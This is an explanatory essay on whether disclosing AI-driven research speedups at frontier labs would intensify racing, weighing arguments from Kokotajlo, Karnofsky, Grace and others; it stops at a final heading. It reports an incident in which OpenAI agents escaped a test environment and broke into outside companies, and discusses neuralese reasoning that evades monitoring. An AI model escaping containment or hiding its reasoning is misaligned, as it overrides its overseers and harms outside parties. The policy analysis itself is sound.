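# The objection that frontier AI developers already race at maximum effort

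## What developers would disclose, and why racing is held against it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all now use their own models to do part of the research that leads to the next ones. A company's research speedup is the factor by which this accelerates its research. With a speedup of two, a team does in six months what would take a year without AI. Companies seldom publish this figure, but some policy analysts want them to.

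One argument against publication is that the news would make rivals race harder. The objection is that the leading developers already race at maximum effort, meaning they could not or would not go faster whatever they learned about each other. If so, the news would change little. Critics of the objection reply that the news would also reach others, including governments, investors and second-tier developers, which are companies that build general AI models but trail the leaders in capability or resources.

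### AI that helps to build its successor

The *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes how companies now use AI agents to write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. This could become a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more of the research that improves AI. If the loop ever ran without human involvement, it would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

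The safety worry is largely that if capabilities arrive faster, people will have less time to measure them, work out the risks and build safeguards. AISI gives offensive hacking and biological misuse as examples of what might come sooner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that automation could reduce human oversight of the research itself, which might create new risks. It is unclear how fast this will happen. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, brought experts together in July 2025 and found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

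Two disclosures from 2026 illustrate what companies have been willing to publish. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

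None of these numbers measures how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which can be much less. Suppose that writing code takes half of the time on a research project, and that AI makes only this half eight times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of its old time, or about 56%, which is a speedup of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speedup of the whole. Anthropic reports that it has already reached this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Choosing which problems to work on is also still mostly human work.

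Google DeepMind made its disclosure in October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on a new model. Its main finding on this subject was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). It also found that AI was taking over some components of the work while humans remained involved.

Both companies had handed part of their research work to AI. Anthropic believed this made its work much faster, while Google DeepMind saw no significant overall effect. Both accounts may be right, since the companies could differ in how well they have adapted the rest of their work. They also looked at different things, as Anthropic mostly counted its staff's output, while Google judged the research process from end to end.

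In late November, less than two months after the report, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covered an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, who called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much looser than the sense in which no human takes part. An outsider cannot easily tell whether anything inside the company had changed since October besides the vocabulary.

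This confusion is one reason people ask for more disclosure. CSET describes public knowledge as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. Outside measurements do not make up for this. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent models on a new and steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI generally as of August 2026. IFP's first recommendation is that frontier companies publicly share information on the trends and risks of automated AI research. People also ask for disclosure because of concerns about power. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and a large research speedup could widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about.

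### Results, methods and access

A company can disclose quite different things under the heading of transparency, and they bear on racing in different ways.

Results are measurements of what has happened, such as a speedup figure, the share of code that AI writes, or an unreleased model's test scores. Methods are what made it happen, such as algorithms, training techniques and the research directions a company has found promising. Access is the use of the models themselves, whether through a public release or an arrangement with outside testers.

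An assessment of Anthropic published on November 5, 2026 shows the company treating these separately. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data on released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That would put the research speedup itself at somewhat under two. The doubling is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's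 overall interval as about 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's access was also limited and did not include unrestricted use of the unreleased models. Anthropic probably disclosed roughly the results and withheld the methods, but outsiders cannot check this because of the redactions.

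Anthropic's stated reason is a fear about rivals, but not the one at issue here. A rival that reads about a better training technique can use it to go faster with the same staff and computers, even if it feels no new pressure. Access can help rivals in a similar way through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and lets followers catch up cheaply. IFP treats distillation as a separate problem. In the same report, it asks companies to publish more about automated research and asks US agencies to help them counter distillation.

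The dispute over racing is about disclosing results, meaning how far AI has sped up a company's research and what its unreleased models can do. A result alone gives rivals no method to copy. If a company announces a twofold research speedup, its rivals become no better at research, but they may change their beliefs about their own position and therefore what they choose to do. Results can still reveal a little about methods. Anthropic's June account, for instance, dates the rise in code per engineer to when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, which could give a competitor a hint about where to invest.

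### How the news could make things worse

The fear is that a rival will learn from the disclosure that it is behind, or further behind than it had thought, and will respond by speeding up or cutting safety work. It might buy more computing power or move staff from products to research. It might also shorten the testing of a new model, or take computing power away from research on how to monitor and control its systems.

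Either step can fail. The rival may already have a good idea of where it stands, from published models or from people who change employers, in which case the announcement tells it little. A disclosure may even be reassuring. A competitor that read Google's October finding learned of no sudden acceleration that it had to match. And a rival that does learn it is behind may be unable or unwilling to respond.

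There is little doubt that companies feel pressure from one another. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. IFP warns that competition could pull investment toward capabilities and away from monitoring and control.

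All of this is evidence that developers watch their rivals and fear losing to them. It is weaker evidence that disclosure would change their pace, because a company under constant pressure can see one more figure and carry on as before. Disclosures also have audiences other than rivals. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June figures, and called for an industrywide pause, while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

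### Racing as behavior and as incentive

In this dispute, a developer is racing only to the extent that it goes faster or takes more risk than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. Speed alone is not enough, because a company that hurries for the revenue, or because its founders hope for medical cures, would hurry even if it had no rivals.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) separates two claims that people tend to conflate. One is that many groups are building AI very fast. The other is that going very fast is their best selfish move. Grace grants the first and doubts the second. She imagines a room full of champions playing chess aggressively when all the prizes go to whoever wins at checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because the incentives don't reward it. She also imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies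 do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A neighboring city's haste is not, by itself, a reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

Axios compares AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, which is a claim about developers' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Whether AI development has this structure depends on what the winner would get, including the chance of losing control of the system. Grace argues that the difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others, and to justify giving up on coordination, since they presume their opponents will never stop. Both justifications depend on the incentives being those of a race.

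The objection about maximum effort is only a claim that the leading developers are already going as fast as they can or will. It could be true even if all of them were making the mistake Grace describes. But her distinction affects what a disclosure might do. If developers race because of what they believe about the prize, information about the prize could slow them down. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios reports that the incident led the company to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. News of this kind is about the prize itself, and a developer doesn't need to be behind in the race to react to it.

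### Existing competitors and newcomers

Economists distinguish between two ways in which the total of some activity can grow. Those already engaged in it can do more of it, which is the intensive margin, or more people can take it up, which is the extensive margin. For AI development the intensive margin is how hard the existing competitors push, and the extensive margin is how many actors compete at all. After a disclosure,

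change in total effort = change in effort among existing competitors + effort of newcomers.

Suppose three companies each put 100 units of effort into frontier AI, and one of them publishes a striking research speedup. Each of the three then adds 2 units, for whatever reason. Because of the news, two other actors start competing for the frontier, and each puts in 15 units. Total effort rises from 300 units to 336, and 30 of the 36 added units come from actors who were not competing before. A second-tier developer is a little harder to classify, since it already builds models. It makes sense to count it as a newcomer if the news moves it from serving its own market to competing for the frontier, and then to count only the effort it puts into competing.

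The sum measures effort, not danger. Newcomers may put all thirty of their units into catching up, without making the world's most capable model any more capable. Two units from a leading developer could add more danger, especially if the developer diverts them from safety work.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has put forward the objection that existing competitors have no slack, meaning no spare money, computing power or staff, and no caution they could still give up to go faster, so their effort would barely change. The main reply concerns newcomers, who may include governments as well as companies. Both the objection and the reply can be right. If the three companies in the example have nothing left to add, newcomers still raise the total from 300 to 330.

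## The case that rivals will race as hard as they can regardless

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo made the objection in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He saw a good chance that a company would train AGI before the end of the decade. He thought its leaders would, by default, keep it secret for some months while they used it to automate their research. He guessed that new frontier capabilities at the time existed for roughly three to nine months before the public heard of them.

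The leaders would want secrecy partly for fear that competitors would race harder to catch up. They might also fear a public backlash or being shut down. Kokotajlo objects that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought they would most likely end up with superhuman AI that they wrongly believed to be aligned, meaning that it had the goals they intended. If it was aligned, the same few people might hold unprecedented power.

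He used to think that openness was the greater danger. It would lead to an intense race, and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or who used AGI to seize power. He gives three reasons for changing his mind:

- He came to believe that the race was happening anyway.
- He had thought too simplistically about openness. There is a lot of room between letting anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and telling nobody that the model exists.
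- He had assumed that the way to keep bad people from seizing power was for good people to build AGI first. He now expected that good people would be tempted to abuse it as well.

The claim that the race is happening anyway is the only one about racing, so someone who rejects that claim could still find the essay's case against secrecy persuasive.

Kokotajlo also hedges this claim. He writes that the race is happening anyway "to a significant extent", and expects that "the rivals will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". Both phrases allow that some developers could go faster. He adds that he is not confident in these views, though he is more confident in them than in any particular policy. The claim about rivals is partly a forecast of how they will behave when someone has AGI milestones to announce, so one could agree with it and still think that developers in 2026 could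 have raced harder.

He suggests that chief executives state that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Reporting rules would make it hard to break that promise unnoticed. For instance, once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. It would let at least ten thousand outside researchers use, under heavy monitoring, every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it is not endangering the public, which its employees could criticize online without asking permission. The company would keep the weights secret so that terrorists could not get them.

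The claim that rivals are already working at full effort is a much better defense of the leaderboard than of the arrangement that gives outside researchers access. The leaderboard discloses results, and a rival already at full effort cannot respond to a high score by working harder. That rival could still gain from access, however, if it obtained enough of the model's output for distillation. Heavy monitoring might prevent this, but access would then be safe because of the monitoring, regardless of how hard the rival was already working.

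### What ChatGPT's release did to companies already competing

Two years earlier, a similar argument came up in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's blog post *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed four kinds of work that could reduce the risk from AI. The controversial one was building a successful but careful AI company, which would keep up with its competitors while caring more about alignment. Many readers worried that such a company would speed everyone up. Karnofsky thought the effect could be small if the company never released anything more advanced than others already had.

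Karnofsky disclosed that his wife, a cofounder and the president of Anthropic, owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. When readers complained that he was playing down this conflict of interest, he replied that he had not meant to claim that his views were unaffected. He has since joined Anthropic himself. His conclusion is convenient for the company, and his estimates of how little it sped up the field are hard for outsiders to check.

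One commenter argued that a careful company at the frontier makes the leader "feel the heat", work faster and release products less carefully. Karnofsky agreed about the direction of this effect but expected it to be small, since the field had many companies and there would be plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did. The commenter replied that few companies were near the frontier. By the commenter's account, almost nobody could then match the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed, Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months, and without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken its time. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

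Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not mean transformative AI will arrive early by the same number of months. The commenter thought it would arrive earlier by at least that much, because an early release also brings forward investment, talent and demand for computing power. The commenter called ChatGPT in particular "a massive game changer for OpenAI and the entire ecosystem".

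Karnofsky gave his version of the maximum-effort argument in answering this. He asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but still released GPT-4 on the actual date. Research would have continued. Money and talent did flood in after ChatGPT, but he expected that most of the progress came from companies that were already active. These had enough money to go "at ~max speed for the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4", so the publicity could not have made them much faster.

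Karnofsky also described two ways investment might respond to news. In the first, investors need months to move their money after something first impresses them, so an earlier shock puts them permanently ahead. In the second, investment depends on how capable the best visible models are, and the date of the first shock matters little. Suppose investors put in 10 units a month before the shock. If they then raise that amount by one unit every month, a shock that comes three months early leaves investment three units higher in each later month, for as long as the growth lasts. But if investment jumps to 20 when GPT-4 appears, whatever came before, an early shock raises it only during the three months before GPT-4. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

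The same reasoning applies to disclosing an unreleased model's abilities, which people would mostly learn about anyway when the company released the model. If investment follows visible capability, disclosure only brings that investment forward by the time left until release, perhaps the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guesses. Disclosing a research speedup is different, because a company can release model after model without outsiders learning how much AI helped to build them.

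Neither side in this exchange had measurements of what the companies would have done without ChatGPT, so the exchange is more useful as an account of the disagreement than as evidence for either view. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, Karnofsky had been more worried about the acceleration that the commenter described, but by 2023 he thought there was less left to accelerate. On that view, AI companies don't always race at maximum effort but can start to after a shock.

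### The argument in steps

Kokotajlo and Karnofsky put the argument in a few sentences each. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. The leading developers already want to go as fast as possible.
2. What limits their speed is computing power and talent, not motivation.
3. News of a rival's research speedup gives them no more of either.
4. The rivals that matter would learn the news anyway.
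5. So disclosure adds little racing.

The reasoning from motivation and resources can be put as a formula:

effort = the smaller of (what a developer wants to do, what its resources allow).

Suppose a company wants to put in 120 units of effort but has the resources for only 100, so it puts in 100. A rival then announces a large speedup, and the alarmed company now wants to put in 150. It still puts in 100. But if it had wanted to put in only 90 before the announcement, its effort would rise to 100. The news leaves the company's effort unchanged only if the company already wanted to put in more than its resources allowed and the news doesn't bring it more resources.

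Karnofsky's comments give some support to the claim that developers already want to go fast. In the playbook post, he wrote that most people pushing AI forward do not believe in or care about the risk of extinction, so how more worried people weigh that risk does not affect what they do. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, many developers are in a hurry for reasons of their own. That makes the objection stronger, because these developers have no new reason to hurry when they hear news about a rival.

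But people can ignore arguments for caution and still react strongly when a competitor overtakes them. And not every developer fits the description. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is hard to reconcile with wanting maximum speed whatever its rivals do. A company willing to slow down on those terms may be at full speed only because it thinks its rivals are close behind. It could then slow down if it learned that they had fallen further back, but learning that they had pulled ahead would not change its pace.

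A company that already uses every chip and researcher it has can still go faster by cutting safety research or testing. The argument therefore works only if developers have already given up all the caution they would ever give up under pressure. That is a much stronger assumption than that chips are scarce, and it needs its own evidence.

The claim that news brings no resources is most plausible over short periods. An announcement does not give a rival more chips next week, but it might help the rival raise money for a larger data center, which would raise its maximum speed a year or two later. Karnofsky's remark about maximum speed covered only the few months between two releases, so it does not rule this out.

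All of this concerns developers who are already competing. Suppose instead that a government could put 50 units of effort into frontier AI but puts in none because it doesn't want to. Only motivation limits its effort, so if a striking disclosure makes it want to put in 30 units, its effort rises from zero to 30. The same formula therefore explains why a newcomer might respond to news even when a leading developer might not, and the critics' case rests on this difference.

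### Rivals who would find out anyway

The claim that rivals would learn the news anyway does not depend on how hard they are working. Suppose China's government had plenty of slack and would start a crash program the day it heard of a large research speedup at an American company. If its spies would report the speedup in any case, an announcement would not cause the crash program. An announcement could also be harmless even if the spies learned nothing, provided everyone who heard it was already working at full speed.

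Kokotajlo is more definite about what China will learn than about rivals' effort in general. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks publishing a company's internal capabilities and its safety case would mostly tell China things it already knew from spying and hacking, or things that would not help it go faster. A safety case, for example, gives reasons for thinking a system is under control, which would not much help someone build a more powerful one.

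If the analogy with the Manhattan Project holds, secrecy keeps information from legislators and independent scientists, who should have it, while the foreign rival still reads the reports. One precedent cannot show that the analogy holds, and the Manhattan Project is well known partly because Soviet spies were so successful there.

The claim could extend to companies at home. In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader thought that people in the industry and investors probably "basically know what is happening" already. The reader added that without credible sources, such talk is easy to dismiss as hype, which makes a broader response harder to trigger. So even people who have heard the rumors may learn from an official figure that the rumors are true. Actors without good spies or friends in the industry would learn more. The claim is therefore strongest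 for a major foreign power and the other leading developers, and weaker for most possible newcomers.

### No effect, or an effect worth accepting

People who say that disclosure would not worsen the race could mean that it would add no racing at all (the strong version), or that it would add some, but the benefits of disclosure would outweigh the harm (the weak version).

The strong version needs every relevant actor to be at maximum effort or already informed. A single government or second-tier developer that sped up because of the news would refute it. The weak version allows for such cases. It only requires that

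benefits of disclosure > harm from extra racing + other costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 20% if companies keep their progress secret. Disclosure lets outsiders find problems, which cuts the chance by 5 percentage points, but it also speeds up the race, which adds 2 points. The chance falls to 17%, so the strong version is false but disclosure is still the right policy. If the extra racing added 6 points instead, the weak version would be false too.

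Kokotajlo's own case is of the weak kind. He accepts that his proposals have downsides, including that bad actors would learn some things sooner, though he expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate this one. He weighs it against 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower for studying the models and checking the safety cases. He also expects a wider range of people to join the debate over risks, and a lower chance that a tiny group uses AGI to gain power over everyone else. These benefits are also estimates, and some are indirect. By his own account, the same small group would still make the decisions, with more people watching and arguing.

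Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took the weak position more explicitly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). He argued that sharing what existing systems can and cannot do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even though it may increase investment in the field. He was also willing to share a little about methods when small improvements in the design of AI agents were hard to separate from the test results. His argument does not depend on rivals being at maximum effort, and it already allows for some newcomers.

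Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong, for example by assuming that a regulation is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. This habit makes the two versions easy to confuse, and it could mislead either side of the dispute over disclosure. An opponent may show that the news would add some racing and conclude that companies must keep it secret, while a supporter may show that competitive pressure is intense and conclude that nothing could add to it.

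The weak version is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions. It gives no reason to publish a figure that would do little good, even if the effect on rivals would be small. Dismissing the newcomers would still require an estimate of how many there would be and how much they would do.

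## The case that disclosure brings in new competitors

Kokotajlo's claim that rivals would find out anyway rests mostly on one foreign power having good spies. In the comments on the AI Futures Project essay where he made it, a critic asked about other rivals, particularly other American companies and the developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The critic did not expect American companies to spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They could therefore learn something new from disclosure, and the critic thought it could also help them act on what they learned.

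### What a follower could gain

The critic expected Kokotajlo's proposals to speed up other developers greatly. Internal test results, outside access to models and employees who talk freely would help them by "pointing at the right research direction", by "helping motivate and secure very large investments", and through distillation.

Knowing which direction to pursue is valuable because so much research fails. Suppose a follower knows five promising ways to train better research agents. Each takes two months to test, and only one works. If the follower tests them in random order, it will take six months on average to find the one that works. If an employee of the leading company publicly mentions which one works, the follower needs only two months. If the follower learns only that the leader's agents have become very good, it still needs six months on average, though it may be less likely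 to give up after two failures.

Another commenter doubted that followers would learn much. This person thought that progress was almost predictable and that people already knew which problems came next, such as getting models to work on longer tasks, remember more and hallucinate less, so anyone who heard that a company was three to nine months ahead could guess that it was ahead on those. That seems right about broad goals but less so about the five approaches in the example, since they could all serve the same goal.

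The critic's remark about investment covers two effects. News can make a developer want to spend more, and it can help a developer that already wanted to spend more raise the money. Suppose a second-tier developer wants to put in 60 units of effort but can afford only 20. If investors respond to the news by funding another 25, its effort rises to 45, while its desired effort is still 60. The news speeds up this developer even though it was already at maximum effort in the ordinary sense of going as fast as it could.

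The two sides nearly agreed about distillation. A commenter who defended Kokotajlo's proposals thought a competitor could learn little from the limited text that the ten thousand monitored researchers would generate. The critic accepted that monitoring could work very well, especially if each researcher had a small allowance and people checked about 0.1% of the transcripts.

The critic suggested that they might really be disagreeing about the size of the total speedup for other developers, which neither of them estimated.

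### When a company's loss is also the public's

The defender replied that the critic had given good reasons for a company not to disclose anything on its own, but that a policy applying to every company should be judged by its overall effect. A competitor catching up always hurts the company ahead, but it hurts the public only if the closer race makes AI more dangerous. The defender therefore thought the main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American competitors were further behind.

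Suppose a company is six months ahead and would spend four of those months on extra testing. If disclosure cuts its lead to three months, it can spend at most three on testing before the others catch up. But if the company would have used all six months to get further ahead, disclosure doesn't reduce its extra testing, because it planned none. So the critic's argument holds only if the leader would spend its lead on caution, and the exchange contains no evidence about whether the actual leaders would.

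The defender wanted to weigh any such loss against the chance that disclosure would bring in groups other than AI companies. Disclosure might also help the companies slow down together. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered a game theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that listed trust between the rivals and some transparency about progress as the two conditions for a coordinated slowdown.

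### Claims that outsiders dismiss as hype

The defender was also the reader who thought that investors and industry insiders "basically know" already, while outsiders can dismiss the same stories as hype. AI companies have promoted their products for years, so a legislator who hears that AI now does much of a company's research can easily take it for marketing. People would also disbelieve an employee who posted the same thing online without convincing evidence, such as logs or internal documents.

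A calculation with invented numbers shows why the source matters. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has greatly sped up a certain company's research, and the company then announces that it has. The company would certainly announce this if it were true, but there is also an 80% chance that it would do so if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the legislator's probability should rise to

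0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%.

Now suppose that independent auditors report the speedup instead. They would report it with a probability of 90% if it were real and 5% if it were not. The legislator's probability should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

The same report that changes the legislator's mind would move a well-informed investor who was already 95% sure only to 99.7%. If the defender is right about who knows what, credible disclosure mostly informs people who now dismiss such claims and has the least effect on the people whose racing the critic fears.

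Some of the people who dismiss the claims as hype could be future competitors. A government or a cash-rich industrial company that thinks automated AI research is marketing has no reason to start its own program. The defender hoped that better-informed outsiders would get involved, presumably as overseers. But the more outsiders believe the disclosures, the more of them could also enter the race, and we can't predict from an argument about credibility which kind of involvement to expect.

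It is also hard to gain credibility without revealing methods. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a member of METR's staff described how the organization gathered information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to show that each question was obviously connected to the risk, and it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all of the material. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

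A skeptic can more easily dismiss a figure from this sort of process. But a company's equivalent of blueprints would include the training methods that a competitor most wants. Independent auditors might avoid exposing those methods by examining them and publishing only a conclusion, but the skeptic would then have to trust the auditors and hope that the company showed them enough.

### What follows if insiders already know

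Announcing a research speedup can alarm rivals and attract investors only if they don't already know about it. A critic of disclosure therefore cannot accept that these insiders are well informed and still expect the news to shock them. Defenders are also inconsistent if they say that secrecy leaves everyone dangerously ignorant but that nobody who might race has anything to learn.

The defender avoids the inconsistency by saying that different people lack the information. This works if all potential competitors are insiders, which is plausible for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but much less plausible for investors as a group. A venture capital firm that owns part of a leading developer probably hears about the developer's progress privately, but a pension fund or a foreign bank may know only what is public and could have more money to invest.

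Even an investor who believes the private rumors may be unable to act on them. A fund manager may have to persuade a committee before investing several billion dollars, and a published estimate from an independent organization might persuade it when "people in the industry say so" would not. In that case the disclosure causes the investment, even though the fund manager learns nothing new from it. A claim about what insiders already know is therefore not enough to rule out that disclosure brings in new money.

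### Careful firms, reckless firms and the value of secrets

The critic raised some further points in the same exchange but thought none of them very strong. One was that information should ideally flow from the most reckless companies to the more careful ones, so it might be better if the companies that spend most on safety kept quiet. A rule that applied to everyone would send information both ways, and the careful companies might even lose more from it. The critic suspected that companies that spend more on protecting their secrets also tend to spend more on safety. If so, a reckless company may have lost many of its secrets already, so it would lose less from a disclosure rule.

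This worry concerns methods more than speedup figures, and a figure from a reckless company could be quite useful to regulators. The critic also agreed that safety spending would probably rise with more transparency, but gave a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would on balance reduce it, because of public relations, legal and economic questions.

The critic was least sure whether more sharing would speed up the whole field or slow it down. Companies could build on each other's work, but they would also have less reason to pay for an algorithm they couldn't keep to themselves. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* describes an extreme version of the second effect in a post about security at AI companies. If anyone could easily steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and hardly anyone would invest much in it.

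Progress can still speed up when companies invest less, however. Suppose three companies each make 100 units of discoveries a year, all different, and keep them secret. Each can build on 100 units. If they share everything and each halves its research, each can build on 150 units, and the frontier moves faster than before. Sharing would slow progress only if they cut research by more than two thirds. But if the companies mostly make the same discoveries, sharing gives each little that is new, and even a small cut could slow progress. It is hard to know which case is closer to the truth, so the critic's caution about this kind of reasoning seems justified.

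### Publishing nearly all of the research

In 2026 the AI Futures Project made a version of this argument central to Plan A, its plan for governing AI. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, and companies would work under "total research transparency". Nearly all their algorithms, code, experiments and training runs would become public at once, but model weights and much of the training data would stay secure. Outsiders could buy computing time in the research data centers and run their own experiments on the newest models.

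The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement. It compares this with two narrower regimes:

- About 47% would leak if research took place behind a security boundary. Auditors could send out redacted reports, and the researchers could come and go.
- About 14% would leak if researchers and auditors had to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside.

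The AI Futures Project calls these estimates very rough and would like security experts to make better ones. Even so, they suggest that secrecy prevents less leakage than it appears to. Publishing nearly everything adds only 20 percentage points to what leaks when researchers are free to leave, because people can often remember an algorithm. The 47% is also a poor measure of how much publishing redacted reports leaks, because the group expects most of the leakage in that regime to come from the researchers themselves.

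A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If this is roughly right, leaked algorithms would be much more useful to a government or company with big data centers than to a small laboratory, so there might be few serious newcomers even if millions of people could read the code.

The AI Futures Project argues that sharing would also remove much of the motive to race. It sees algorithms as AI companies' main advantage over one another, and companies have little reason to race for an advantage that everyone will share. Its example is "neuralese", in which a model would reason in a form that people cannot read, unlike the written reasoning that developers can now monitor. Many researchers would regret losing that ability, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. Under total research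 transparency, a company would immediately see any serious attempt by a competitor and get the results, so it could safely leave neuralese alone. The group thinks that more moderate kinds of transparency would reduce the motive to race much less.

Plan A does not rely on this change of motive alone, since the two governments would also limit algorithmic progress directly. It favors letting lagging companies catch up, including those in other countries, because this would keep any one company or country from gaining too much power. The critic of Kokotajlo's essay treated the same effect as a drawback. Both could be right, since catching up is less dangerous when a treaty limits how fast everyone may go. Plan A does raise concerns about covert projects outside the treaty, which leaked algorithms would help.

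*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model from November 2026, also gives mixed support to sharing. Usually a company does not bear all the risk its research creates. In the model, this problem disappears if every company publishes its findings at once, because they all then work from the same frontier. But adding companies still raises the total risk in the cases the model was fitted to. A defense of sharing based on the model therefore has to account for how many new competitors sharing would create.

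Companies are unlikely to disclose their research voluntarily. A METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence liked the idea of total research transparency, but thought it would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and giving up much of the United States' lead over China. The writer thought a more limited system based on outside auditors would most likely have to do instead.

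### Letting rivals use internal models

Another proposal from 2026, internal model transparency, leaves the algorithms secret. Once a company used a model internally, it would have to offer the model to researchers at other AI companies. The aim is to make automated AI research a less attractive way to win.

Suppose Anthropic has the best internal model for coding and Google DeepMind has the best data on scientific research. Today only Anthropic can use that model to speed up its work. Under the proposal, Google DeepMind could use it too, combine it with its own data and perhaps build the better model for science. Anthropic would have paid for a research tool that helped its rival as much as itself. Each company would then have a reason to let others pay for the next coding model. Companies seem to care about this kind of advantage. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its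 models after OpenAI's staff used Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch.

The proposal's author concedes that it would probably speed up total progress in the short term by letting lagging firms back into the race, and that a slowdown is easier to arrange among fewer companies. Coding models also bring in a lot of revenue, so companies would keep improving them for that reason alone. It could be hard to stop a company from offering its rivals a weakened version or charging them an absurd price. The author leaves open which firms would be entitled to access, which matters a great deal for how many firms compete. If only the leading developers could use each other's models, few newcomers would benefit. Each second-tier developer given access would get a frontier research tool and outputs that it might use for distillation unless someone prevented it.

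### Publishing only the speedup

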